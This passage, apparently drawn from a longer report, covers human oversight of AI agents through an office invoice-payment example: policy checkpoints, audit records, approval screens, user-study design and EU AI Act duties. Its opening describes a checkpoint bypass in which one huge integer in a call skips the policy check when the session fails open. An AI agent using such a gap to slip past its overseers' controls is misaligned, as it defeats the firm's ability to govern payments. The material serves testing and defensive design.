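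All four consult the same policy service. In each full run, Shaw made 1,865 comparisons between the wrapper and the other three, and the decisions, reasons and audit entries always matched.

The hook sometimes produced no decision at all, a failure these comparisons couldn't include. One rule limited a search to 100 results, so the policy should refuse a request for 10³⁰. The other three checkpoints refused it and logged the refusal. The hook couldn't process whole numbers of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more, so it never consulted the policy about this request. In a session set to fail closed, it refused the call but left no decision record. In a session set to fail open, it passed the call on to the coding agent's own permission check and added one to a count of missing evidence. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore avoid the policy by adding one huge number to any call.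 The 186 test cases that came with the software missed the fault, but five of the 1,360 that Shaw generated revealed it.

Some rules could not work. The hook and the gateway could each carry less than a quarter of the 1,540 cases, mostly because of how the test was set up. But if a gateway doesn't pass on a call's destination, the policy treats a rule about destinations as "not applicable" and allows the call. A firm that lets its agent contact only certain websites would get no protection from that rule at such a gateway. The log marks the rule "not applicable", so an auditor who reads each rule's result can find the gap.

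Shaw also broke the checkpoints on purpose. In 217 cases, a checkpoint dropped the details of a call before asking for a decision. In 97 of these, the decision was the same anyway, and the loss could be detected only by comparing the recorded request with the original call. An audit record should therefore include the request exactly as the policy received it. Oathpost is only one system, and its author wrote the tests. But a contractor can use the same method on any product by sending one forbidden payment through every route and checking that the log records every refusal.

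### What "approved by a human" proves

An ordinary log would have marked every dangerous command that Anthropic's paid testers let through as "approved by a human".

The label may not identify the person who acted. NovaFabric used to export actions taken with a shared password-like token as if a named user had taken them. It now records whether the identity came from a shared token or a personal login. Until version 0.107, one person could also fill both roles in one of its two-person checks by entering a second name.

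To judge the approval, the accountant needs the request as the manager saw it, with the actual account number and any warning, not just a copy of the standard template. The record should also show which details were hidden behind a click and whether the manager opened them. Such a record can also protect the manager, because if the screen never mentioned that the account number had changed, the accountant can see that the design was at fault.

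Viewing time is informative mainly when it is short. A manager who viewed a new account number for two seconds probably didn't check it, but three and a half minutes prove little, because the manager may have been away from the screen. The typed digits don't prove that the manager called anyone, so the accountant should still phone the printer.

The audit record should include a reason for any decision that goes against the software's advice. NovaFabric has experimental commands that record the context of a decision, any override and the explanation for it, without affecting the decision itself. Seyedkazemi Ardebili does not list viewing time among the things they record. If the reviewer blocks a payment and the manager approves it anyway, the entry should show the reviewer's objection, the manager's answer and the reason side by side. The interface should ask for a reason only in such cases,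 because people would soon just type "ok" if every request required one.

### Whose name goes on an agent's action

In PegasusAI Studio, agents run under the identity of the person who uses them, with no account of their own and no rights that the person lacks. When an agent repaired and restarted a failed reconstruction of a black-hole image, the scheduler recorded the new run as the user's. This keeps responsibility with a person rather than a generic "agent" account, and lets the computing centre apply the controls it already has.

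However, the scheduler's record doesn't distinguish jobs the person started from jobs the agent started. If the office copied this arrangement, the bank's records would show "manager" whether the manager or the agent made the payment. The office's own record therefore needs to name both the agent that made the payment and the person it acted for. NovaFabric's experimental records include this kind of delegation.

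### Limits on watching the manager

The entries that help the accountant also reveal when the manager works, how quickly they decide and how often they overrule the software. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this surveillance problem.

Thareja and colleagues separate records of activity from the content of conversations. PegasusAI Studio always keeps usage figures for each user and a history of failed runs. It keeps the text of prompts and replies and the details of tool calls only if the user agrees, and users can change their minds later. The consent question has no preselected answer, and if the software can't read the setting, it treats the answer as no. Administrators can still see how much each person uses the system, including those who decline. NovaFabric, by contrast, currently stores prompts and responses at every recording level.

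Consent works less well in an office, because employees may not feel free to refuse and the firm needs a record of its payments whether or not they consent. Limits on access, retention and use offer better protection. The retention periods below are examples, and the law may require longer ones.

| Data | Who can read it | How long | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls, rules, decisions and outcomes | Manager and accountant | As long as the invoices | Accounts and disputes |
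| Screens shown, documents opened and reasons | Manager; accountant when investigating a payment | As long as the invoices | Explaining that payment |
| Viewing times | Manager; accountant when investigating a payment | Until the yearly audit ends | Investigations and better screens, never staff ratings |
| Chat that led to no action | Manager | 30 days | Fixing faults, if the manager agrees |

NovaFabric's dashboard has an audit role that can read records but can't change anything, which would suit the accountant. The firm should also log who opens the records. The manager should be able to read their own entries and add a correction as a new entry, leaving the original in place.

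Deleting an old entry breaks the hash chain, so NovaFabric encrypts personal details with a separate key for each person and later destroys the key, which leaves the record intact but the details unreadable. This works only if someone turned on the encryption before recording began, and it doesn't cover images and some other files. A legal hold, an order to preserve records for a dispute, takes priority over erasure. In NovaFabric, a single active hold currently blocks erasure for everyone, so a dispute over one invoice could keep every employee's details readable until it ends.

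## Testing whether the interface improves supervision

The rewritten June request shows the new account number, and the audit record shows what the manager did about it. Both look better than what the office had before, but they may not help the manager stop more bad payments or the accountant explain more of them. The company that sells the agent can test this before it sends the new screens to thousands of offices, starting with checks that take a day and moving on to ones that take months.

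### Expert inspection

An inspector works through a list of tasks and checks that every label is accurate and every button works as described. The walkthroughs by Michael and Roesner are a good model, since they revealed a "Needs approval" setting that sometimes let the agent act without asking. For the new screens, the inspector would edit an amount, refuse a bill "by any route", press "Stop" halfway through a payment, and then look up each step in the record. Two or three inspectors should do this separately, because they will notice different faults.

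A fixed checklist makes products easier to compare. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a scorecard for the security of agent platforms from a review of 50 papers. Only three of those papers were audits and two dealt with operations, so the scorecard draws on much more research about attacks than about running agents from day to day.

Inspectors can prove that a fault exists without recruiting participants. If "Stop" fails once, it needs fixing. But inspectors already know that the account number matters, so they can't show how often a busy manager would overlook it.

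### Can the operator say what the agent may do now?

In a comprehension test, an operator looks at the interface and says what the agent may do at that moment. The five outcomes used earlier to measure the office's realised authority make good questions. For each one, the manager answers "the agent alone", "the agent with my approval" or "nobody", and the tester compares the answers with what happens in a test account.

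Someone who read the old settings page perfectly would score only three out of five, because the page was wrong about payments to unvetted companies and about the client list. The tester should therefore also compare the manager's answers with the page. If a wrong answer matches the page, the page needs correcting; otherwise, its wording is at fault.

Five questions are too few to judge one person, since someone who guesses among three answers will get at least three right about one time in five. The tester can add questions by changing something and asking again. For example, after the manager clicks "don't ask again" on a message to the caterer, the tester might ask, "Can the agent email the client list tomorrow without asking you?" The tester learns more from this than from asking what "default mode" means, because a person can recite a definition from memory without being able to predict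 what the agent will do.

The test shows whether people understand correctly when asked, but it can't show whether they will use that knowledge. A manager who knows that new account numbers need checking may still click "Pay once" between phone calls without checking.

### A comparison with planted errors

To study behaviour, the company can recruit office managers, assign each at random to the old or the new approval screen, and have them all supervise the same scripted day. Most of the agent's actions are correct, but researchers plant errors in a few, such as an invoice with a thief's account number, so they know which actions a participant should have stopped. If only the screen differs between the groups, a difference in results too large to be chance must come from the screen.

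| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that never took effect, divided by all that the agent attempted | Counting a refusal as a success when the agent gets the same result another way |
| Wanted actions completed | Required actions that ran, divided by all required actions | Leaving this out, so that blocking everything looks perfect |
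| Time including set-up | Time spent learning the screen, writing rules, answering requests and repairing mistakes | Counting only the answers |
| Workload | Ratings of effort, time pressure and frustration, and performance on a second job such as answering the phone | Assuming that low effort is good, when it may mean that nobody is checking |
| Situation awareness | Share of correct answers when the test pauses and hides the screen | Asking only about the present and not about what comes next |
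| Accuracy of reconstruction | Share of questions about past events that a reader answers correctly from the audit record | Marking "the record doesn't show this" as wrong when it is true |

Set-up time can reverse the result of a short experiment. Rules that take 30 minutes to write and save two minutes a day recover that time after 15 working days, but a one-hour experiment would include all of the set-up time and almost none of the savings.

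Another useful measure of human effort is the share of work people must review to reach a chosen level of reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach 76% reliability.

Situation awareness probes interrupt the task without warning. The screen goes blank, and the participant answers questions such as these:

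- Which invoice is the agent working on?
- Why is one payment waiting?
- What will the agent do if you don't answer by five o'clock?

Participants' answers to the probes help explain why they missed an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that people can't act on a warning sign they never noticed, and that a poor layout or showing the sign too briefly can hide it. A participant who never saw the new account number needs a different screen from one who saw it but didn't find it suspicious. But the probes also teach people what to watch, so some participants should do the task without them.

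### Confidence is a poor stand-in

Asking participants whether they felt in control is easy, but it may not show whether an interface improves supervision. People in Yan's experiment reported high control under all three designs, including the one under which the most overreach got through.

Two other experiments found the same kind of gap. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. They ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. The study therefore measures perceived, behavioural and effective oversight separately. In the office, these would be whether the manager feels sure, opens the invoice, and stops the wrong payment.

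*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, a long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small but important errors. A new display showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The saved time is a benefit, but a company that measured only speed and confidence would have concluded that people were supervising the agent better.

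Ratings are still worth collecting, because people who hate a screen will look for a way to switch it off.

### Telling good judgement from general caution

Signal detection theory combines the hit rate, which is the share of harmful actions that a person stops, with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of wanted actions that the person stops.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. It defines effective oversight as detecting errors reliably and intervening effectively. The paper is theoretical, so it offers a way to measure supervisors but reports no measurements. It covers both inaccurate and unfair outputs, which may need different tests because a supervisor can spot a wrong account number in a single request, but can detect a pattern of paying small suppliers late only by looking across many.

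Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well a person tells harmful actions from wanted ones:

*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Someone who stops half of the harmful actions and half of the wanted ones has a *d′* of 0, which is no better than chance, while someone who stops 84% of the harmful actions and 16% of the wanted ones has a *d′* of about 2.

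The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence a person needs before refusing:

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)]

A positive *c* means that the person leans towards letting actions through. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that tests of AI tools often miss this bias, because two interfaces can produce the same accuracy while moving people's thresholds in different directions. People using one interface would then pay more thieves, while people using the other would delay more payments to honest suppliers.

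Yan's published rates can serve as inputs:

| Design | Overreach stopped | Wanted actions stopped | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 0.24 − (−1.56) ≈ 1.81 | 0.66 |
| Automated reviewer | 53.9% | 3.1% | 0.10 − (−1.87) ≈ 1.96 | 0.88 |

Reviewers using the design that stopped less overreach were slightly better at telling good actions from bad. By this calculation, they stopped less because they required more evidence before refusing an action.

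These rates are pooled for whole designs, however, and don't measure the participants' judgement. The reviewer had already let 8 of the 11 wanted actions run, so participants in that group could wrongly refuse only the other three. The 3.1% corresponds to 15 refusals, which is 11.4% of the 132 wanted actions that participants saw. With that false-alarm rate, *d′* drops to about 1.30. That figure isn't comparable with 1.81 either, because the reviewer may have sent participants the three hardest cases. The original difference of 0.15 is also smaller than its own standard error, which is about 0.19 even if every decision counts as independent, so the two designs could easily be equally good at separating wanted from unwanted actions.

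*d′* for a single person is even less certain. If a manager catches all four planted errors, the hit rate is 100% and *z* is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, recommends adding one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors:

(4 + 0.5) / (4 + 1) = 90%

With no false alarms among 14 good payments, the same correction gives a false-alarm rate of 0.5/15, or 3.3%, and *d′* is about 3.12. If the manager had missed one of the four errors, *d′* would have been 2.36. Because one unlucky click can lower a good supervisor's score this much, it is safer to combine results from several test sessions.

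The researchers also have to decide beforehand what counts as a false alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts a hold as a false alarm if the action breaks no written rule, and says the checker should take the matter to whoever is responsible for the decision. By that standard, a manager who delays a good payment to call the printer makes an error, even though the June request includes an instruction to call when the account number is new. The company could score "asked for more information" separately.

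### How many participants it takes

Suppose each participant meets one planted error. The company expects people with the old screen to catch 14% of these errors, close to the rate among Anthropic's paid testers, and hopes that the new screen will double it to 28%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size (the test's power), and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none. The number of people needed for each screen is

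*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.14 × 0.86 + 0.28 × 0.72] / (0.28 − 0.14)² ≈ 129

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The expression in brackets measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the company wants to detect.

Comparing two screens therefore takes 258 people. To detect a smaller difference, such as 14% versus 18%, the company would need about 1,315 people per screen. Many user studies of agents have a few dozen participants, so one that finds "no difference" in rare errors may have been too small to detect one.

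Planting more errors per person reduces the number, but by less than one might think, because careful people tend to catch all of them and careless people none. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, four errors each bring the requirement down to

129 × [1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3] / 4 ≈ 62 people per screen

The correlation is an assumption here, and a small pilot study could estimate it. The extra errors also make participants suspicious.

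### Rare errors, practice and low stakes

Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, while an office that pays 14 invoices a month might see one fraud among 168 payments in a year. The difference affects how a sensible person should answer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, which for payments is

*β* = (good payments / bad payments) × (stakes on a good payment / stakes on a bad one)

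The manager should stop a payment when its details are at least *β* times as likely to come from a bad payment as from a good one. *β* is the ratio of good payments to bad ones, multiplied by the stakes on a good payment and divided by the stakes on a bad one. The stakes on a payment are the value of deciding it correctly plus the cost of getting it wrong. If they are €5 of the manager's time on a good payment and €1,840 on a bad one, then *β* in the office, which has 167 good payments for every bad one, is 167 × 5/1,840, or about 0.45. In an experiment where half the payments are bad, *β* is 5/1,840, or about 0.003, and participants should stop almost anything that looks slightly odd. A high catch rate in such an experiment therefore partly reflects how many of the payments are bad.

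Researchers can also make participants more alert without meaning to distort the results. Wu and colleagues put participants in a privacy-conscious frame of mind so that their answers would match how they would train a real assistant. That makes sense for learning what people want, but it would be a bad way to learn what they do when they are tired or distracted.

Practice is a problem whenever the same person tries both interfaces, because people usually do better the second time. Li and colleagues gave each of their 16 participants three comparison tasks with each interface, and varied the order of the interfaces and which tasks went with each one. This keeps practice from favouring one interface on average. Planted errors need more care, because a participant who discovers a false account number in the first interface will look for one in the second. If the test measures whether people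 catch an error they don't expect, each person should use only one interface.

Participants also have little to lose. Small bonuses for good decisions help, but they don't have to explain a missing €1,840 to the firm's owner. In some set-ups, participants can't actually intervene. For instance, the people who supervised an agent on manipulative web pages were watching a recording.

### Simulated users

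Researchers can try many designs by using models to simulate users, because the models cost little and don't get bored. Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for this in *Janus*. One part runs an agent with different ways of involving the user in permissions, and the other automatically evaluates those designs. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios with three synthetic responders, which are programs that answer in place of a person.

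In these tests, user input could significantly strengthen privacy and security, and AI help with decisions could reduce users' mental effort. No design did best in every situation. Brigham and colleagues also conclude that designers have to account for permission fatigue.

The abstract mentions no human participants, so the results show what happens if users answer in certain ways, but not whether they will. Brigham and colleagues give an example of the difficulty, in which someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion and the user may be the only one who knows whether this person is a relative. A simulated user has whatever information the researcher gave it. A program also can't get tired, so any finding about mental effort is an estimate of how a person would feel.

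Comparisons with real people give further reasons for caution. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), which proposes a method for testing products on simulated users, cites several studies in which simulated and human behaviour differed in ways that depended on the task. *PrivacySIM* (2026) examines whether models can simulate people's privacy choices, partly using the data from Wu and colleagues. In those data, the same person might share their location with one app but not another, and few requests got the same answer from everyone. A handful of invented characters is unlikely to reproduce this variety.

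Some simulations don't prioritise realism. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (2026) includes an "AI-generated user study" of permission choices, in which the model was instructed to always put a valid questionnaire structure ahead of realistic behaviour. Answers produced this way can be used to test software, but not to draw conclusions about people.

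Simulation can offer a better way to score supervisors, though. *ReplayRCA* (2026) replays agents' runs to work out how much damage a supervisor's intervention prevented, then subtracts a penalty for interruptions. Of the five models tested as supervisors, the best prevented a net 29.1 points of damage over 87 runs. The model quickest to intervene did so in 8 of 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, but this did almost no harm because the agent still finished the task. Counting only false alarms would have made that model look more harmful than it was. The company could score human supervisors in the same way if its scripted agent can continue realistically after a refusal.

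The company could use simulated users to rule out versions of the new approval screen that fail even when the user answers perfectly. It would still need the 258 people to find out whether real users give better answers with the remaining version.

### Reconstructing past events

The audit record needs its own test, with readers who weren't there when the events happened. The contractor could stage a month of work in a test account, keep a private list of what really happened, and give the record to several accountants. For each of ten payments, they would answer questions such as these:

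1. Who or what asked for the payment?
2. Who or what approved it, and under which rule?
3. Did the approver's screen show that the account number had changed?
4. Did the bank pay?

Some entries should be left out on purpose. If the log has no reply from the bank, the correct answer to the last question is "the record doesn't show this". The score should separate wrong answers from answers that say the evidence is missing, because an accountant who confidently blames the wrong person does more damage than one who asks for more evidence. Half the accountants could use the timeline and half the raw entries, to show whether the timeline helps.

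The questions also have to cover how entries relate to each other. An unrelated system, also called Janus, stores a signed record from which anyone can recalculate each decision. While building its tests, its developers found a fault in how the system matched approvals to proposals, although the audit had confirmed every decision as correct. *Janus* (2026) concludes that checking decisions one at a time won't reveal this kind of fault. A test of the office's record could include a payment made using an earlier payment's approval, and ask which payment the manager had approved.

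In a trial of the same system with loan applications, a model sometimes declared a smaller amount than the applicant had requested. The software correctly approved the declared amount and recorded a consistent decision, so only a reader who opened the original request could have noticed the discrepancy. The accountants should therefore get the invoices as well as the records, and at least one invoice should disagree with its record.

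Answers to "Why did this go wrong?" are harder to mark. The contractor can check one with the replay method by changing the step that the accountant blames, rerunning the staged month, and seeing whether the wrong payment disappears.

A good score shows that the record contains enough information and that a reader can find it, but not that the manager's decisions were sound or that anyone will open the record before January. Staged events are also tidier than real ones, since the contractor knows about every payment.

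### Following real offices for months

Only a field study can show what happens after managers get used to the screens. They may stop reading them, collect permissions, or forget how to check an invoice by hand.

There is little work of this kind. In Bilal and colleagues' review of research on agents that run computer networks and IT systems, 28 of the 185 works reviewed directly evaluated systems based on language models, and none of those 28 was mainly a long-term study of human factors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes a similar gap in oversight research generally, where most discussion is conceptual or based on controlled studies with artificial checking tasks.

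There are smaller studies of real work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who introduced and who caught each error in three real experiments. One group of agents, called "cogs", analysed data and helped steer the work. People caught 12% of the cogs' errors in the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Agents often found problems through code and log files, while people checked whether the results made scientific sense. People also made errors, mostly slips. In one case, a person said no data had been collected yet, and the agent leading the team corrected this from the files on disk. An office study should likewise count the manager's mistakes and how many of them the agent catches.

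Counting corrections in records of real work misses errors that nobody noticed. A period with no recorded errors also proves little. If an office makes 168 payments in a year and finds none wrong, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true error rate is below about 3/168, or 1.8%, which still allows for three wrong payments a year.

The company could avoid both problems by planting errors in real offices. Suppose 60 offices agree to take part. Thirty get the new screen at once, and the others get it after six months. Each month, every office receives one fake invoice with a changed account number, and the software blocks its payment. Over a year, the 720 planted errors would be enough to show whether the catch rate falls as the screen becomes familiar. Twice a year, the managers also repeat the comprehension test and check five invoices without the agent.

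The staggered start helps to separate the effect of the screen from everything else that changes in a year, such as a new model or a new default. The study itself will still affect the results. Managers have to know in advance that fake invoices will come, and this will probably make them more careful, so the catch rates will be somewhat too high. The company should promise in writing that no employer will see an individual manager's score. Otherwise managers have a good reason to refuse to take part, or to hold every invoice for a day to be safe.

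## Checking the interface against the law

A company that sells an office agent in the European Union must also check its interface against the law, chiefly the EU's AI Act. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and most of its human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and others fall on the deployer, which uses it at work. In the office example, the vendor is the provider and the firm of thirty people is the deployer.

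### Which systems, and from when

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two kinds of high-risk AI system. The first is a system that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment. The second is a system with a use on a list of sensitive uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

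The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so the high-risk duties don't bind anyone yet. If a model is on the market before its cut-off date, the provider can keep selling it under the old rules until it significantly changes the model's design. Makers of agents may soon lose this exemption, because they often change models and defaults, and a regulator could treat some of those changes as significant.

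The EU postponed the rules partly because technical standards were late. A system that conforms to an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. The rest, including any on oversight or logging, were still in development. The international body ISO is writing its own standard on human oversight. While the EU was still considering the postponement, Johann Laux, who studies oversight law at Oxford, said on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface* that the ISO standard was not near completion.

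Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk and are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements are still to come.

### Questions for a reviewer

The European Commission publishes the Act online article by article. The articles that apply most directly to the interface are Article 12 on logging, Article 13 on instructions for use, Article 14 on human oversight and Article 26 on the deployer's duties.

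Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The amount of oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

A reviewer can turn each duty into a question about a screen or a record:

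| Article | Duty | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | People can understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly | Does the live display show that the agent is stuck or has left its task? |
| | They can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Does the approval request point out what is unusual, or only warn that AI makes mistakes? |
| | They can interpret its output correctly | Can the manager tell the recorded payment details from the agent's explanation? |
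| | They can disregard, override or reverse its output | After a refusal, can the agent still make the payment another way? |
| | They can stop it, and it halts in a safe state | Does "Stop" reach the agent's helpers and account for payments already sent? |
| 12 | The system automatically logs events throughout its life, including those that help identify risks | Can the accountant see which rules applied on the day of a wrong payment? |
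| 13 | Instructions are complete, correct and clear, and explain the oversight measures and, where relevant, the logs | Does each permission mode do what the instructions say? |
| 26 | Overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Can the manager tighten a rule without waiting for the contractor? |
| | The deployer monitors the system, reports risks and suspends use if necessary | Can the manager suspend the agent and report a fault from the same screen? |
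| | The deployer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | What is the oldest entry the accountant can open? |
| | An employer tells affected workers and their representatives before using the system | Does the firm have a dated copy of the notice? |

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, and the log must identify both people. The two-person check does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

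For other high-risk systems, Article 12 states the purposes of a log but doesn't list the fields it must contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues, on its own reading of the law, that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy the Act when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which such logs may not show. But Article 12 doesn't mention what an approver saw on the screen, so until a standard or a court settles the question, a provider could argue that a log of tool calls is enough.

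### No minimum for human performance

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but gives no way to measure effectiveness. It sets no minimum share of errors people must catch and no maximum number of approval requests per hour. Article 13 requires the instructions to state how accurate the AI system is, and by which metrics, but they only need to describe the human oversight measures. The vendor of a high-risk agent would therefore have to tell the office how accurate the agent is, but not how often people using the approval screen notice a mistake.

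Even if an interface has every feature in the table, people could still approve most dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Nobody yet knows whether a court would call that oversight effective. The requirement that people can "remain aware" of automation bias may not help much, because a warning didn't stop the students in Skitka's flight experiment from following wrong prompts.

A single minimum catch rate would suit few systems, because a radiologist checking scans and a manager checking invoices have different training and face different risks. But the Act could have required providers to measure and disclose the catch rate without setting a minimum.

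### The case against oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them. In his view, requiring oversight anyway gives a false sense of security, makes faulty systems look legitimate and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. The objection applies equally to a firm that buys an agent because "a human approves every payment".

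On the podcast, Laux cites studies finding that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. This trust is misplaced if that human can't oversee the system effectively. The human may also take the blame for the technology's faults, becoming what Laux, borrowing Madeleine Elish's term, calls a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Laux's example is two Boeing crashes that people first blamed on the pilots, although an automated system had kept pushing the nose down. A manager who clicked "Yes" on a request that never showed the account number could be blamed just as unfairly.

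Defenders of the Act can reply that it doesn't rely on the overseer alone. Under Article 14, human oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. A provider also can't escape those requirements by adding an "Approve" button. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines say that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk.

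In another reply on the podcast, Ali Shah of Accenture, which advises companies on using AI, argues that people want someone to be accountable for decisions that affect them. He sees oversight as one part of a larger framework that includes training staff and deciding not to use a technology that isn't ready.

These replies answer the charge that the Act treats a human overseer as a cure for a bad system, but not Green's point that people may be unable to do the job. Settling that requires evidence about the particular people and interface. Green wants agencies to provide this evidence and submit it for public review before they adopt an algorithm.

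Laux also favours testing overseers. A company can meet a formal requirement by giving an overseer two sheets of instructions, but it has to test that person afterwards to find out whether they worked. Laux accepts that this is slow and expensive. The expense is a good reason not to demand an experiment from every small firm, but a weaker reason to exempt a vendor that sells the same approval screen to thousands of offices.

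### Regulating the interface directly

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose writing rules for the interface itself. They analysed 22 publicly available systems that carry out multi-step work with tools, and found six design patterns that a regulator could require:

- **Visible thoughts, plans and actions.** The user can follow each step, although the reasons shown may not match the agent's actual reasoning.
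- **Control transfer.** The user can pause or stop the agent, or take over.
- **Watch mode.** On sensitive sites such as a bank's, the user has to supervise directly and the agent collects less information.
- **Custom rules.** The user's rules override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions.
- **Editable memory.** The user can read, correct and delete what the agent has stored about them.
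- **Visible sandbox.** If the agent has low-level control of a computer, the screen shows that it is working in an isolated environment and whether the isolation still holds.

A rule about what an interface must show can force developers to change the software behind it. For example, to show whether anything has leaked out of a sandbox, a developer first has to build a monitor that detects leaks. The law already regulates some interfaces, such as by requiring an unsubscribe button in marketing emails.

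Feng and colleagues advise regulators to start with the patterns that developers have least reason to adopt. Many developers already show an agent's thoughts because this makes the product easier to use, but few show the condition of the sandbox, such as its age or any evidence of a leak. Feng and colleagues would eventually have regulators cover the popular patterns too, since a company might otherwise remove them for convenience or after a marketing test.

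The analysis shows which designs exist, but not whether they help people supervise. No one yet knows which measures of a sandbox's condition are reliable either, so an interface that uses a bad one could show a green tick beside a sandbox that has already leaked.

Cookie consent shows how rules of this kind can fail. European law requires websites to get consent before storing most non-essential cookies. Websites responded with banners, which many visitors dismiss without reading. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum requirements they had drawn from European law. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the reject button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

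Websites had to ask for consent to cookies, but they controlled the layout and often had a commercial interest in a "yes". An agent's vendor has a similar interest in "Always allow", because an agent that rarely stops to ask seems faster. A law that only required more approval requests would probably repeat the cookie problem and add approval fatigue.

A sandbox display avoids part of this problem because the user doesn't have to click anything, and the monitor behind it is useful even if the manager never looks at the screen. People can also ignore stop buttons and editable memory until they want to use them. Feng and colleagues recommend testing how any new rule affects users and having outside evaluators check that each required feature works, both of which would have helped with cookie banners.

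### The office manager's interface

Before looking at any screens, the reviewer has to decide whether the office agent is high-risk. The agent answers routine mail, books travel and pays invoices. None of these tasks makes it a safety component or resembles the listed uses mentioned above, so it is probably not high-risk as the firm uses it.

The vendor's marketing could change that answer. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system presented as suitable for almost any task counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if an advertisement shows the agent ranking job applicants. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads this as applying to agent platforms. The office could therefore be using a high-risk system even though it uses the agent only to pay invoices.

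Suppose the vendor properly excludes recruitment from the system's intended purpose, but the manager asks the agent to rank job applications that arrive by mail. The firm has then changed that purpose and may take on the provider's duties, even if the manager approves each rejection.

Two duties already apply, whether or not the agent is high-risk. According to the European Commission, since August 2026 providers have had to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with one. The reviewer should therefore check whether an automatic reply makes this clear to the caterer. The firm must also take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, though the 2026 amendments make clear that it need not guarantee a particular level.

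If the agent does turn out to be high-risk, the office's interface and records give mixed results:

| Article | What the reviewer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The rewritten request shows the new account number, and "Stop" lists unfinished payments | The features exist; only a test can show whether managers use them well |
| 12 | The record links each request to the rules, the decision and the outcome | Good, if every route to a payment is logged |
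| 13 | The settings page is wrong about two of the five outcomes | The instructions are incorrect if they tell managers to rely on this page |
| 26, overseers | The contractor wrote the rules and left, and the manager can't change them | The manager needs more authority, or someone to call |
| 26, logs | The firm keeps payment records as long as the invoices, but viewing times only until the yearly audit ends | Some viewing times may disappear too early |

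If the firm had kept its records only for the legal minimum of six months, it could have deleted the entry for 12 June in mid-December, weeks before the accountant came to investigate the payment. Keeping payment records as long as the invoices avoids this. However, a viewing time recorded in December could be gone by February, when the audit ends. If viewing times count as automatically generated logs, the firm would have to keep them for at least six months unless data protection law requires otherwise.
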